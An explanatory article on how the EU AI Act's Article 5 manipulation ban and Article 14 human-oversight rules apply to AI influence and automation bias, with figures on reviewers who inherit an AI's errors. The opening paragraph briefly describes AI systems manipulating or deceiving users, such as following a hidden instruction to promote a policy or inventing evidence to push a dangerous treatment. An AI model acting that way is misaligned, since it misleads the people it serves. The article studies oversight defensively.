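Article 5's ban doesn't cover most of the influence that researchers have measured. A chatbot that openly argues for a tax with accurate facts isn't manipulating anyone in the ban's sense. A hidden instruction to promote a basic income is closer to deception, but a regulator would struggle to show significant harm from an average shift of one point. A diagnostic program with an unintended bias uses no manipulative technique at all. The ban could apply more easily to an AI that invents evidence to talk someone into a dangerous treatment. Developers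 can also reduce some deception directly. Instructing GPT-4o to use only truthful arguments made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories.

Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems, which include those for screening job applicants and many medical devices. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely on the AI too much, which the article calls automation bias.

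Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems. Under the proposal, the rules would have to apply by December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and by August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 therefore can't be counted on to protect people in December 2026.

Even when it applies, the requirement to be aware of automation bias is modest. In Vicente and Matute's Experiment 3, people who had just read that AI can be biased still accepted about a third of the wrong labels. Vicente and Matute add that current laws don't define adequate supervision or specify which skills an overseer needs. They also point out that people may follow an AI against their own judgement because they fear blame if they contradict it and turn out to be wrong. A legal right to override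 the AI won't help much if an employer asks for a justification only when someone overrides it.

### Overseers who have learned the bias

A human overseer catches an AI's error by disagreeing with it. An overseer who has learned the AI's bias will disagree less often on exactly the cases where disagreement matters. The figures from Vicente and Matute's Experiment 3 show how much protection this could cost. Suppose that reviewers check 100 samples of the kind the AI always gets wrong:

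| Reviewer | Errors caught out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Has never used the AI | About 95 |
| Sees the AI's labels, unwarned | 65 |
| Sees the AI's labels, warned | 68 |
| Used the AI before but no longer sees its labels, unwarned | 76 |
| Used the AI before but no longer sees its labels, warned | 85 |

Hiding the AI's answer from experienced users restores part of the protection, but they are still less independent than reviewers who have never worked with the system. These numbers come from one short task that people do almost perfectly alone. In a harder task, reviewers without the AI would miss more errors, and the AI's correct answers would help more.

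Adding a second reviewer may help less if both reviewers have learned from the same AI. If two unwarned reviewers each miss 35 of the 100 errors independently, both will miss only about 12 of the same ones. But if they have learned the same rule from the AI, their misses will tend to overlap more, and in the worst case the second reviewer catches nothing that the first one missed. The AI Act requires at least two people to confirm a match from certain systems that identify people remotely, such as by face recognition, before anyone acts on it. The second confirmation is weaker evidence if both people may be repeating a mistake they learned from the system.

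Inherited bias can also make oversight look more successful than it is. As reviewers start to make the same errors as the AI, they override it less often, and a manager may conclude that the AI has improved. Human oversight can still protect people, but an organisation has to test the reviewers as well as the AI. It could regularly ask them to judge cases with known answers without the AI's help. If it doesn't yet know where the AI fails, it could give a random sample of cases to people who have never worked with the system and compare their judgements with the usual reviewers'.
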